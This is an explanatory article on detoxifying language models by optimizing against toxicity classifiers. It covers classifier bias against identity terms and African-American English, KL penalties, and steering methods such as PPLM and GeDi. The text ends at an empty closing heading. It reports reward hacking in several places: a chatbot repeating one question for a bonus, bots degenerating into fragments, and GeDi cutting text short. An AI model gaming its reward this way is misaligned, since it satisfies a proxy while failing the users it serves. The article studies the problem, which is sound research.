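# How detoxification of language models exploited toxicity classifiers and degraded text

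## How toxicity classifiers became training targets

Detoxification is the practice of making a language model produce less toxic text, or of using a model to rewrite toxic text as harmless text. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. It learns them from large quantities of web text, some of it insulting, obscene or hateful, so it sometimes writes insults too, even after a harmless opening. From 2019 on, researchers tried to reduce this by optimizing models against a toxicity classifier, a second model that scores how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or hateful.

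Toxicity scores often improved greatly. But some of the resulting models repeated themselves, avoided writing about minorities or wrote broken sentences, and human judges sometimes saw less progress than the scores suggested. Other runs showed no such damage. Reward hacking means that a model gains its score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. Whether the bad cases were reward hacking depends on how the classifier works, how strongly the training optimized for its score, and what else the researchers measured.

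### From rated comments to a score

Many of the classifiers in this research derive from work at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early one. The researchers started with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters labeled each comment as toxic or non-toxic, and the researchers trained a neural network to predict those labels from the text alone.

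A much larger collection came from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017 and made its archive public. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1.8 million comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten people rated a typical comment and more than a hundred rated some. Each comment's label is the fraction of raters who found it toxic, so a comment that three in ten found toxic is labelled 0.3. A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict that fraction.

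Research groups built their own classifiers from this data. At DeepMind, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained one on the vote fractions and reached 96.8 percent accuracy. Only 8 percent of Civil Comments are toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would already be right about 92 percent of the time. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, used the same comments but discarded those that between 10 and 50 percent of raters had called toxic. As a result, their classifier was not trained on many of the cases about which people disagree.

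The most common classifier is Jigsaw's own Perspective API, which has been free to researchers since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool, and counted 61 that used it to judge language models and 29 that used it to filter training text. The same tool often did both jobs. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

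### What the score means

Perspective's toxicity scores run from 0 to 1. According to documentation that a user quoted on GitHub, the score is the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. Welbl and colleagues point out that a text scoring 0.7 is therefore not more severe than one scoring 0.5, because the higher score only reflects the classifier's greater certainty that the text is toxic. A threat in unusual wording could well score below a plain swearword.

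Researchers disagree about whether the score can be read as a probability. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treat it as one because Jigsaw calibrates it, adjusting the raw output so that roughly 70 percent of texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real comment section. If the score is exactly right for an even mix but is applied to a collection where only 8 percent of comments are toxic, and toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same as before, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of toxicity by 0.08/0.92. A comment scoring 0.7 then has about a 17 percent chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.9 about 44 percent. Counting everything above 0.5 as toxic can still serve to compare two models, but it is a poor estimate of how many toxic texts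 either of them writes.

When a model is trained with one minus the toxicity score as its reward, the reward rises with the classifier's confidence that nobody will object. A decent sentence on a touchy subject therefore gets a lower reward than an empty one, even though neither would offend anyone.

The classifier also matches human judgment less closely on machine-written text. RealToxicityPrompts reports that three of its authors, judging 100 web documents by hand, agreed with Perspective 88 percent of the time (correlation 0.83). For 100 texts by GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, agreement fell to 80 percent and the correlation to 0.65. The samples are small, but the drop appeared before anyone had optimized a model against the score.

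### Why harmless sentences score badly

Dixon and colleagues found that early classifiers gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score, and traced this to the training comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. Since just under a tenth of the comments were toxic, these figures imply that about half the comments containing the word were toxic, perhaps more. The network had too few harmless examples to learn to distinguish the word from the abuse that often accompanied it. Toxic comments also tended to be short, and the classifiers were sensitive to length.

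To correct this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the identity terms (words naming a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim") at each comment length. This helped without hurting overall accuracy. Jigsaw then used the same technique in Perspective, and Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of its toxicity model with the sixth. One of their measures is the chance that a harmless sentence with a given identity term scores lower than a toxic sentence from the rest of the test set. For "homosexual", it rose from 0.43, which is worse than random guessing, to 0.91. For "gay", it rose from 0.57 to 0.84. These results are for simple template sentences; on real comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less.

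The association partly reflects the data. In Civil Comments, raters found 28 percent of comments mentioning homosexuality toxic, compared with 8 percent of all comments. A classifier that gives higher scores to comments that mention it matches this average difference, but it also wrongly raises the scores of the harmless majority of those comments.

Dialect causes a second problem, and this one comes partly from the raters. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two large sets of rated tweets and found that markers of African-American English correlated with the labels "offensive" (0.42) and "abusive" (0.35). A classifier they trained on the first set labeled 46 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in white-aligned English. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday"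 a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent, though speakers of the dialect understand the two sentences as equally harmless.

To test whether raters were misjudging the dialect, the team asked crowd workers whether tweets could offend anyone, and told some of them which dialect each tweet was probably in. Telling them lowered the average rating for tweets in African-American English from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. So some of the "toxicity" in the labels reflected raters' unfamiliarity with the dialect. The size of the effect in ordinary use is less clear. Across 100,000 random tweets, the correlation between Perspective's score and the dialect was only 0.056, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 in the two rated collections. Other researchers had gathered one of those collections by searching for terms from a hate-speech list.

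When a toxicity classifier used in training wrongly flags harmless text, the error recurs at every update and pushes the model away from a subject or dialect, whereas the same error in comment moderation holds up one comment.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its two numbers

Before 2020, there was no common way to compare detoxified models. Gehman and colleagues introduced one that most later work uses. They scored sentences from a large collection of English web pages with Perspective, took 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves became about 100,000 prompts, averaging around twelve tokens. About 22,000 of the prompts score as toxic by themselves, and about 77,000 do not.

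In the test, a model continues each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores every continuation. Two figures come out:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

On the non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. Both figures measure a model's worst output in 25 tries, not its usual output. If all prompts were alike, a toxicity probability of 0.48 would mean that only about one continuation in 39 was scored as toxic.

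Welbl and colleagues observed that continuations of 20 tokens can be too short for anyone to judge whether they are toxic, and that stopping at a fixed length can cut a word in the middle and leave "ass" at the end, which sets off the classifier. A more important problem for the later cases is that neither figure depends on whether the continuation makes sense, so a model that answered every prompt with the same pleasantry would get a nearly perfect result.

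### How a score gets into a model

The most direct way to train a language model against a classifier is reinforcement learning by policy gradient. The model being trained is called the policy because it chooses each token. In REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient algorithm, the policy generates a text and the classifier scores it. The algorithm then makes each token in the text more probable if the score was better than a baseline, such as the recent average, and less probable if it was worse. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works on the same principle but restrains how far a single update can move the probabilities, which makes training steadier. Both algorithms need only the classifier's score, not access to its internals, so a remote service like Perspective can provide the reward.

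Developers can also train a model to condition on the reward. They put a marker for the score in front of each text, train the model on the marked texts as usual, and start generation with the marker for the best score. Gehman and colleagues tried a simple version on GPT-2, with one marker for toxic documents and one for non-toxic documents. It lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.44.

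Filtering is a cruder method, in which the trainer scores the training text for toxicity, discards whatever scores too high, and trains on the rest. When the same team trained GPT-2 further on only non-toxic documents, its toxicity probability fell to 0.23.

Steering changes how a trained model generates text without changing its weights. In PPLM (plug and play language models), a small classifier predicts toxicity from the model's internal activations, and the program shifts those activations at each step to lower the prediction. GPT-2 with PPLM reached 0.17, but the team drew only 10 continuations per prompt because the method is slow, and the worst of 10 tends to be less toxic than the worst of 25. GeDi, another steering method, combines the main model's token probabilities with those of a smaller language model trained on rated text.

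The last method is to generate several texts with the model and keep the one with the lowest toxicity score. Xu and colleagues drew ten samples, while Welbl and colleagues drew up to four, stopping once a sample scored below 0.01.

These methods differ in how strongly they exploit the classifier's mistakes. Picking the best of K samples can multiply the probability of any text by at most K, so a weird text that the model would write once in a million tries stays rare. With filtering, the model learns to imitate the human-written documents that the classifier didn't reject. This can eliminate a subject or a dialect, but it doesn't search for strange strings of words that score well. Policy-gradient training can find such strings because it samples from the model, makes high-scoring samples more likely, and then samples again from the updated model, a cycle it can repeat for thousands of steps.

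### The penalty for moving away

To keep such training in bounds, researchers usually add a cost for departing from the original model. Write p0(y) for the probability that the original model gives to a text y, p(y) for the trained model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training then maximizes

average of r(y) − β · KL(p, p0)

where the average runs over texts that the trained model writes. KL(p, p0), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y)/p0(y)) over the same texts. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours texts that the original would seldom have written. The number β sets the price.

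The best possible solution has a simple form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use to explain what the penalty does:

p*(y) = p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β · log Z − β · KL(p, p*). The first term is fixed, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when p equals p*. The ideal trained model is therefore the original model with each text reweighted by its reward, and a small β makes the reweighting extreme. Real training runs only approach this optimum, and some stop far short of it.

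An example with invented numbers shows how sharp the effect is. A prompt begins "My new neighbours are". One continuation, "a gay couple who run the bakery", is on topic and harmless, but the identity term "gay" lowers its non-toxicity score to 0.60. Another, "very nice very nice very nice", scores 0.99. The original model is 1,000 times less likely to write the repetitive continuation than the first one. After training, the repetitive continuation is exp(0.39/β)/1,000 times as likely as the first.

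| β | Boost to the repetition from its higher reward | Repetition relative to the sentence after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 times | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 49 times | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | about 2,400 times | 2.4 |
| 0.02 | about 290 million times | about 290,000 |

At β = 0.2 the repetition is still rare. It becomes as likely as the sensible sentence at about 0.056, and more than twice as likely at 0.05. A researcher who lowers β a little to get better scores can cross that point without seeing any sign of it in the reward, which keeps rising.

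If the classifier is repaired so that the sentence about the neighbours scores 0.95, the repetition drops to 0.002 times the probability of the sentence at β = 0.05. The β at which the two are equally likely falls by a factor of ten, to about 0.006. Below that value, the penalty for moving away from the original model is so weak that the blandest text is still the more likely output.

Korbak and colleagues argue that with no penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a model that can write only one sentence, however good. So repetitive text from a detoxified model doesn't by itself prove that the classifier was wrong.

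### Measuring what the classifier leaves out

Researchers mostly check for damage from detoxification with two automatic measures, both based on perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a text with perplexity 20 is as hard for a language model to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens. The first measure is the perplexity of the detoxified model's output, computed with a model that has not been detoxified. A high value often signals disfluency. The second is the detoxified model's perplexity on ordinary human text, where a rise means that the model has become worse at predicting such text. One measure can change without the other, so it matters which one a paper reports.

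Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. N-gram diversity helps detect this repetition. An n-gram is a run of n words, and the usual measure divides the number of different n-grams by the total. "Very nice very nice very nice" has five two-word runs but only two different ones, a diversity of 0.4, while the sentence about the bakery scores 1. Neither perplexity nor n-gram diversity measures whether a text answers its prompt, and there is still no good substitute for human readers in judging that.

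### Reward hacking and four tests

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, did much to popularize the term reward hacking. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and disables its own vision. Here, the term means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing what the measure is meant to reward. It does not imply that the system intends to do so.

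A related idea is overoptimization, in which training keeps raising a proxy score while the quality it is meant to measure improves at first and then stalls or falls. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment in which researchers split a set of human preference judgements in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a chatbot against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other's.

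When detoxification damages a model, the cause might be reward hacking, distribution collapse, or a more ordinary problem, such as training on the wrong kind of text. Four questions help to tell these causes apart.

1. **Did the optimized score improve?** If it did not, the run simply failed, and nothing was exploited.
2. **Did an independent measure fail to follow?** Human judges are the best such measure. A held-out classifier, one that judged the outputs but took no part in training or selecting them, is weaker evidence than it looks, because two classifiers built from Jigsaw's ratings are likely to share the same mistakes about identity terms and dialect. Perspective judging a model that trained on Perspective's own scores is no check at all.
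3. **Did the gap grow with optimization pressure?** Pressure here means a smaller β, longer training, stronger steering or a larger K. Damage that is just as bad under light pressure probably has another cause. Xu and colleagues, for instance, put part of the harm they measured down to a mismatch between the online comments in their training data and the tweets in their test.
4. **Can one name the flaw in the classifier?** A collapse onto one bland sentence can happen with a faultless reward, so repetition alone does not settle the matter. The case is much stronger when a researcher can point to the specific error that raised the score, such as a penalty on the word "gay", and show that the model's output moved in exactly that direction.

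## Dialogue and story models trained against classifiers, 2019 to 2020

Researchers first tried reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier on a small chatbot. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) believed they were the first to use reinforcement learning to reduce toxicity in open-domain dialogue, which is conversation on any topic. They also trained the same chatbot to ask questions, which produced a clear case of reward hacking to compare with the toxicity runs.

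Saleh and colleagues explained in the slides for their conference talk that they wanted a toxicity reward because a model that learns to imitate how people talk also picks up how badly they treat each other, so better imitation does not lead to better conversations.

### A chatbot that practices on its own copy

The team started from VHRED, a model made of three recurrent networks, which process text step by step and carry information forward from earlier steps. The first network reads the user's message word by word. The second updates once per message to keep track of the conversation. The model uses the second network's state to compute a bell-shaped probability distribution, then samples a list of numbers, z, which serves as a rough plan for the reply. The third network turns this plan into words from a vocabulary of 20,000. The team trained VHRED on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit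 forum for casual chat.

For the reinforcement learning, the model talked to a fixed copy of itself. Each conversation began with a random opening line from the training data and stopped after seven messages, because longer ones tended to degenerate and go off topic. The team had five rewards:

- **Toxicity:** a penalty equal to the probability, according to a classifier, that the reply is toxic.
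- **Question:** a bonus if the reply contains both a question word and a question mark.
- **Repetition:** a penalty for reusing words from the bot's earlier messages, not counting question words and very common words.
- **Sentiment:** a bonus for replies that another network, DeepMoji, associates with cheerful emojis.
- **Similarity:** a bonus for staying close in meaning to the other speaker's message.

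The toxicity classifier was trained on 160,000 comments from the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a public contest. It was a simple naive Bayes and logistic regression model that added up evidence from the words in a text. It scored each reply in isolation, so it could not assess whether the reply suited the conversation.

The team compared two ways of training. One was REINFORCE applied word by word. The other was their own method, VHRL (variational hierarchical reinforcement learning), which also treats the choice of z as an action. It minimizes

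−R · [a · log p(z) + b · log p(words given z)]

where R is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less, and a and b set how much each level matters. Word-level REINFORCE has only the second term. With the first term, training can also favor a whole kind of reply over others, whatever its exact wording. Neither version includes a KL penalty, so nothing in the objective holds the model to its original way of talking.

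### Less swearing, similar ratings

REINFORCE and VHRL lowered the toxicity score about equally well. The paper argues that word-level training is enough because toxicity depends mostly on word choice.

As a further check, the researchers had the models answer 10,000 messages from the test set and counted the replies with swearwords. VHRED swore in 1.5 percent of its replies, or about 150. After training on the toxicity reward, the rate was less than a third of that. This drop is weak evidence of better behavior, because the classifier was trained on comments labeled for obscenity as well as for insults and threats, so one would expect it to penalize swearwords. The count also misses insults in clean language and polite replies that have nothing to do with what the user wrote.

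Human raters could have caught both, but the team did not ask them about toxicity. It recruited 100 crowd workers for two studies. The workers chatted with the bots for at least three turns each, then rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity and contingency (how far the replies depended on the user's messages). One study tested bots trained on all five rewards together.

| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Contingency | Total |
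|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHRED, no reinforcement learning | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 |
| REINFORCE | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 13.84 |
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 14.49 |

Saleh and colleagues conclude that REINFORCE made the language less toxic and more positive but slightly reduced conversation quality, while VHRL avoided that reduction. In the separate ratings, REINFORCE's loss came entirely from diversity, which fell by 0.76, while contingency rose by 0.33 and the quality rating hardly changed. Diversity also fell slightly with VHRL.

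The toxicity reward is unlikely to have caused this. The team put the five rewards on a common scale and added them with weights of 0.5 for repetition, 0.25 for questions, 0.15 for sentiment, and only 0.05 each for similarity and toxicity. The study is therefore mainly a test of the other rewards. Although half of the total weight went to avoiding repeated words, users still found the REINFORCE bot less varied than the model it came from.

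The differences may also be due to chance, since the paper gives no margins of error. A later paper from the same group, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), collected 40 ratings per bot on five similar scales. The 95 percent interval for a bot's total was mostly plus or minus one to two points. If the earlier ratings were anywhere near as noisy, a gap of 0.43 is little evidence of a real difference.

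For the toxicity reward by itself, the relevant results come from the other study, in which each bot had trained on a single reward.

| Reward and method | Diversity | Total as printed | Sum of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, REINFORCE | 4.06 | 11.98 | 13.44 |
| Toxicity, VHRL | 4.34 | 12.82 | 14.32 |
| Question, REINFORCE | 2.45 | 9.80 | 11.23 |
| Question, VHRL | 4.47 | 14.14 | 15.48 |

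The printed totals of 11.98 and 12.82 can't be compared directly with VHRED's 14.27 to judge how much toxicity training damaged the chatbot. The 14.27 comes from the study of combined rewards, and the single-reward study lists no rating for VHRED. The single-reward study's printed totals are also between 1.2 and 1.6 points lower than the sum of the ratings next to them for all ten bots, and the paper does not explain why. The totals in the study of combined rewards do add up. Going by the sums, the VHRL bot trained on toxicity (14.32) is level with VHRED, and the REINFORCE bot (13.44) is somewhat below it. This is only a rough indication, because the ratings come from separate studies.

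### One question, over and over

The paper reports that the chatbot trained with REINFORCE quickly learned to exploit the question reward by asking a single question again and again. The rule required only a question word and a question mark, so the repeated question earned the bonus every time and gave REINFORCE a better question score than VHRL.

Users disliked the result. Of the ten bots, this one had the lowest diversity rating, 2.45, and the lowest total, while the VHRL bot, which asked fewer questions, had the highest total. The case passes all four tests for reward hacking fairly easily, because the score rose, human judges disagreed with it, the bot that raised the score further got worse ratings, and the rule has an obvious flaw. Yet the bot with the repeated question also had the longest conversations in the study, at 12.98 compared with 11.68 for the VHRL bot, and the team had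 meant conversation length as a sign of engagement.

The group had seen something similar in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), where they trained chatbots on a fixed record of conversations between people and bots. One method, Batch Q, estimates how much reward will follow each possible next word and picks the word with the highest estimate. The resulting bot asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens allowed per sentence. Its messages ran together fragments like "where did you say to me?" and "you are so good".

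The constant questions are reward hacking because they exploit a flaw in the reward, but at least some of the broken grammar probably comes from wrong predictions of the reward. Batch Q learns from a fixed record, so it cannot try a word and observe the reward. Its estimates can be far too high for words that rarely occur in the record, and because it always picks the word with the highest estimate, it tends to pick those words.

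A KL penalty helped with both. The 2019 paper reports that it kept the language plausible, and that a bot trained with it on the question reward alone got a respectable total of 14.71 out of 35. In the 2020 paper, all the methods shared one mix of rewards:

| Bot | Diversity | Total out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| VHRED, no reinforcement learning | 4.05 | 16.03 |
| Batch Q | 1.15 | 8.70 |
| Q-learning with a KL penalty | 2.65 | 12.18 |

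Batch Q's diversity rating is close to the lowest possible score of 1. The penalty restored about half of the lost diversity, but the bots trained with it still repeated themselves more than VHRED did. Jaques and colleagues suspect that their dataset of about 45,000 exchanges was so small that the bots settled on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in it.

### Was the toxicity reward harder to exploit?

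Saleh and colleagues describe the repeated question, then write that their new reward functions, such as toxicity, are "less easy to exploit". Their results fit this claim but also have a simpler explanation.

A bot that asks everyone what they do for fun would also get a nearly perfect score under the toxicity reward, because the question offends nobody. The toxicity reward therefore has the same weakness as the question reward, in that it scores a property of the words and ignores whether the reply makes sense. The two rewards probably had different results because the model had less to gain from the toxicity reward. VHRED swore in only 1.5 percent of its replies, so most of them were presumably close to the best possible toxicity score already, and the model could improve by dropping a few words. By contrast, it could earn the question bonus in every turn that did not yet contain a question.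 If so, a model with more toxic habits or a longer training run could have fared worse under the toxicity reward.

The diversity ratings are the best evidence in the paper's favor. The toxicity bots' ratings of 4.06 and 4.34 are far above the 2.45 of the bot with one question and not much below VHRED's 4.43 in the other study. Users would have noticed if the toxicity bots had come to repeat only a few safe sentences.

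One of the paper's sample conversations looks like a milder form of evasion, which would have been harder to spot. When a user calls the VHRL toxicity bot an idiot, it answers, "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a big deal to me." The bot trained on sentiment greets a user with almost the same remark. It is suspicious that a stock phrase turns up under two different rewards for pleasant language. But the researchers selected these two examples, and VHRED may already have produced the phrase often before this training. The paper does not count how often each model uses it before and after training, which would be needed to find out. The researchers also did not check whether the toxicity bots had become less likely to talk about particular groups of people, although Dixon and colleagues had already shown that classifiers trained on rated comments can penalize the word "gay".

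The authors also argue that a combination of rewards is harder to exploit than any single one, because the goals sometimes conflict. The later Batch Q bot is a partial counterexample. It did little except ask questions, even though its reward had eight parts, with a weight of 0.10 on questions and 0.30 on avoiding repetition.

In their 2020 paper, Jaques and colleagues computed toxicity scores with the same classifier, but they trained only on rewards that seemed to correlate with users' upvotes, and toxicity was not among them. The most similar reward they used was the sentiment of the bot's own messages, which was also scored by a neural network. The bot trained on it became more positive, and users who talked to it were more positive too. But despite a KL penalty, its diversity rating was 1.88 and its total 12.05, the lowest of the eight bots in that comparison and well below VHRED's 16.03.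 Optimizing against a classifier of pleasant language could therefore make this type of chatbot monotonous, at least when it learned from a small, fixed dataset. In Saleh and colleagues' self-play runs, the sentiment bots kept diversity ratings of 3.90 and 4.32.

### GPT-2 and a classifier of social norms

None of these studies asked people to judge toxicity itself. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether a text violates social norms, which was the property they were training for. This property is broader than toxicity. A calm description of someone robbing a neighbor could count as a violation even though it insults nobody.

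"Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models" (2020) describes fine-tuning GPT-2 with a policy-gradient method. A classifier judged whether the model's text violated social norms, and its output set the reward or penalty. The classifier agreed with human judgments 81 to 90 percent of the time. The training reduced norm-violating text by 27 to 61 percent across five data sets.

On some of the data sets, human judges found a smaller improvement than the classifier measured. For science-fiction stories, the classifier measured a 55 percent reduction, while human judges found a 31 percent reduction. For a balanced set of toxic and non-toxic text, the figures were about 35 and 13 percent.

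Steady classifier errors would make the improvement look smaller than it was, so an error rate of 10 to 19 percent does not by itself explain this result. Suppose that 40 percent of a model's sentences violate norms before training and 20 percent afterwards, and that the classifier mislabels 15 percent of both violating and acceptable sentences. It flags 43 percent of the sentences before training and 29 percent after, a drop of about a third, when the true number has halved. The measured drop is smaller because the number of false alarms stays roughly constant.

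The classifier can show the larger drop only if its errors shifted in favor of the trained model, as one would expect if the model had learned which violations the classifier misses. But careless or inconsistent human judges also flag some harmless sentences every time, which shrinks the drop they report in the same way. So the gap suggests mild overoptimization but doesn't prove it. Even on the less favorable figures, people saw an improvement.

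The evidence on text quality is thinner. Perplexity stayed steady in the runs on social norms. In the two toxicity runs it rose from 54.8 to 62.3 and from 50.5 to 60.1, increases of 14 and 19 percent. These increases are noticeable, but a model that had started to write nonsense would normally show much larger ones. Peng and colleagues report no measure of repetition, and they cut each output at its first punctuation mark. If GPT-2 had learned to write one acceptable sentence and then repeat it, their evaluation would not have detected this.

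## Steered decoding and the loss of minority topics and dialect, 2021

Steering methods, unlike the chatbot training, do not change a model's weights. Xu and colleagues tested two of them, PPLM and GeDi, along with two simpler methods, to see whether detoxified models could still handle harmless text by and about minorities, a question the chatbot studies had left open. The models handled this text worse than other text, and the gap widened when the researchers increased the strength of the steering in one test.

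### PPLM: shifting the model's memory

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. As GPT-2 reads or writes a text, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to predict the next one. PPLM alters these stored results, guided by a toxicity classifier that in this case had only one layer. Each new token takes four steps:

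1. GPT-2 computes its usual probabilities for the next token, and the classifier estimates how likely the text is to be toxic.
2. The program calculates the gradient of that estimate, which is the direction in which a small change to the stored results would lower it fastest, and shifts them slightly that way. It repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. GPT-2 computes new probabilities from the altered results.
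4. The program blends the new probabilities with the original ones and draws the next token from the blend.

The shift in step 2 also includes a KL penalty, and the blend in step 4 is a similar safeguard. Dathathri and colleagues warn that without these safeguards, the method soon produces "fooling examples", unrealistic text that satisfies the classifier. Lecture slides by Bhattacharjee and Ajith, *Mitigating Bias and Toxicity*, illustrate this with a film review that just repeats the word "great".

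Even with the safeguards, steering GPT-2 toward positive or negative opinions lowered human fluency ratings from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. The rating rose back to 3.29 when the team generated several passages, discarded repetitive ones and kept the one that the classifier scored best.

Steering reduced toxicity most after nonsense strings that other researchers had designed to provoke racist output. After these strings, GPT-2 wrote toxic text 63.6 percent of the time without steering and 4.6 percent with it. Results on ordinary prompts were mixed, with toxicity falling from 12 to 4 percent after the word "Jews" but rising from 8 to 10 percent after "Blacks".

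### GeDi: a second model that reweights every token

GeDi uses a smaller language model as a guide. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained the guide on comments that each began with a marker for toxic or non-toxic. It can therefore give any text two probabilities, one as a toxic comment and one as a non-toxic comment. At every step, the program adds each possible next token to the text so far and compares the two. In the version that the team published a year later, *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021), the calculation for a text of t tokens is

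g = P(text | non-toxic)^(1/t) / [P(text | non-toxic)^(1/t) + P(text | toxic)^(1/t)]

new probability of the token ∝ original probability × g^ω

Here g is the guide's estimate that the text is non-toxic, and ω sets the steering strength. The program also removes some of the tokens with the lowest g. Two runs of the guide cover the whole vocabulary, so GeDi takes about 0.1 seconds per token, compared with 3.1 for PPLM.

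GeDi's default strength for detoxifying GPT-2 is ω = 30, which is very aggressive. Suppose one token would give the text a g of 0.9 and another would give it a g of 0.7. GeDi favors the first by 8 percent at ω = 0.3, but by a factor of about 1,900 at ω = 30. Raising ω has much the same effect as lowering β in training with a KL penalty, except that GeDi works token by token.

Judging token by token has its own weakness, because the program must judge unfinished sentences. An early version of the detoxification guide sometimes produced very short samples that broke off mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues think this happened because the guide could not classify a text as non-toxic with high confidence until the text had ended, so ending early was the safest choice. They fixed the problem by building in a prior assumption that the text was harmless. If their diagnosis is right, this was a small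 but clear case of reward hacking, in which the system improved its score by ending the text early.

The published version did well with human judges. On 100 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, steering the largest GPT-2 model cut the share of toxic continuations from 49 to 16 percent, while fluency barely changed, from 4.10 to 4.07 out of 5. The judges rated only toxicity and fluency, not whether the continuations were relevant to the prompts.

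### Tweets in two dialects

Xu and colleagues applied PPLM and GeDi to GPT-2 medium, the same model Dathathri and colleagues had used. They also tested two simpler methods. One was further training on non-toxic comments, intended to make GPT-2 less likely to produce toxic text, and the other was picking the least toxic of ten samples. All four methods used training data from Civil Comments, excluding comments that had divided the raters. The team ran the official PPLM and GeDi code, according to its code page, *detoxifying lms*. It mostly kept the settings from the original papers.

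For the dialect test, Xu and colleagues used pairs of tweets from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020). Groenwold, Ou and colleagues had collected 2,019 tweets in African-American English and paid crowd workers to rewrite them in standard English. The "White-aligned" tweets are therefore translations rather than tweets by white users. Native speakers of the dialect checked 156 pairs and found that 90 percent kept the original meaning. Xu and colleagues then used Perspective to separate toxic pairs from non-toxic ones.

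For the identity test, the researchers collected tweets that contained at least one of 26 words, such as "gay", "latina" or "Muslim", removed those that Perspective flagged as toxic, and picked 1,000 of the rest at random. The filtering made the test lenient because it removed the harmless tweets that a classifier was most likely to misjudge.

The researchers measured how well each detoxified model predicted these texts. Perplexity rose sharply on toxic tweets, as intended, and less on non-toxic White-aligned tweets. It also rose disproportionately on non-toxic tweets in African-American English and on those with identity terms. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on the non-toxic White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms, so the typical token became about half as likely in the first group and less than a quarter as likely in the second.

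### Turning up the strength

Xu and colleagues also varied ω, which sets the strength of steering in GeDi. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. As ω increased, the ratio rose to around 400.

The main comparison used ω = 0.3, a hundredth of the default, because the default gave nearly infinite perplexities. This is unsurprising, since the default raises g to the 30th power. If a person chose a word with a g of 0.5 where other words had 0.9, that word would become about 45 million times less likely relative to the others. And if the calculation included GeDi's filter, a single filtered word would make the perplexity of a tweet infinite.

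The gap was already threefold before steering, so the final figure reflects an existing weakness that steering made worse. Groenwold and colleagues had asked crowd workers to compare unsteered GPT-2's continuations of the two versions of each tweet. The workers rated the continuation of the standard English version higher in quality 54.5 percent of the time and that of the dialect version 32.8 percent. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) reports that later models are also worse at filling in missing words in the dialect than in mainstream English.

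### What the crowd workers saw

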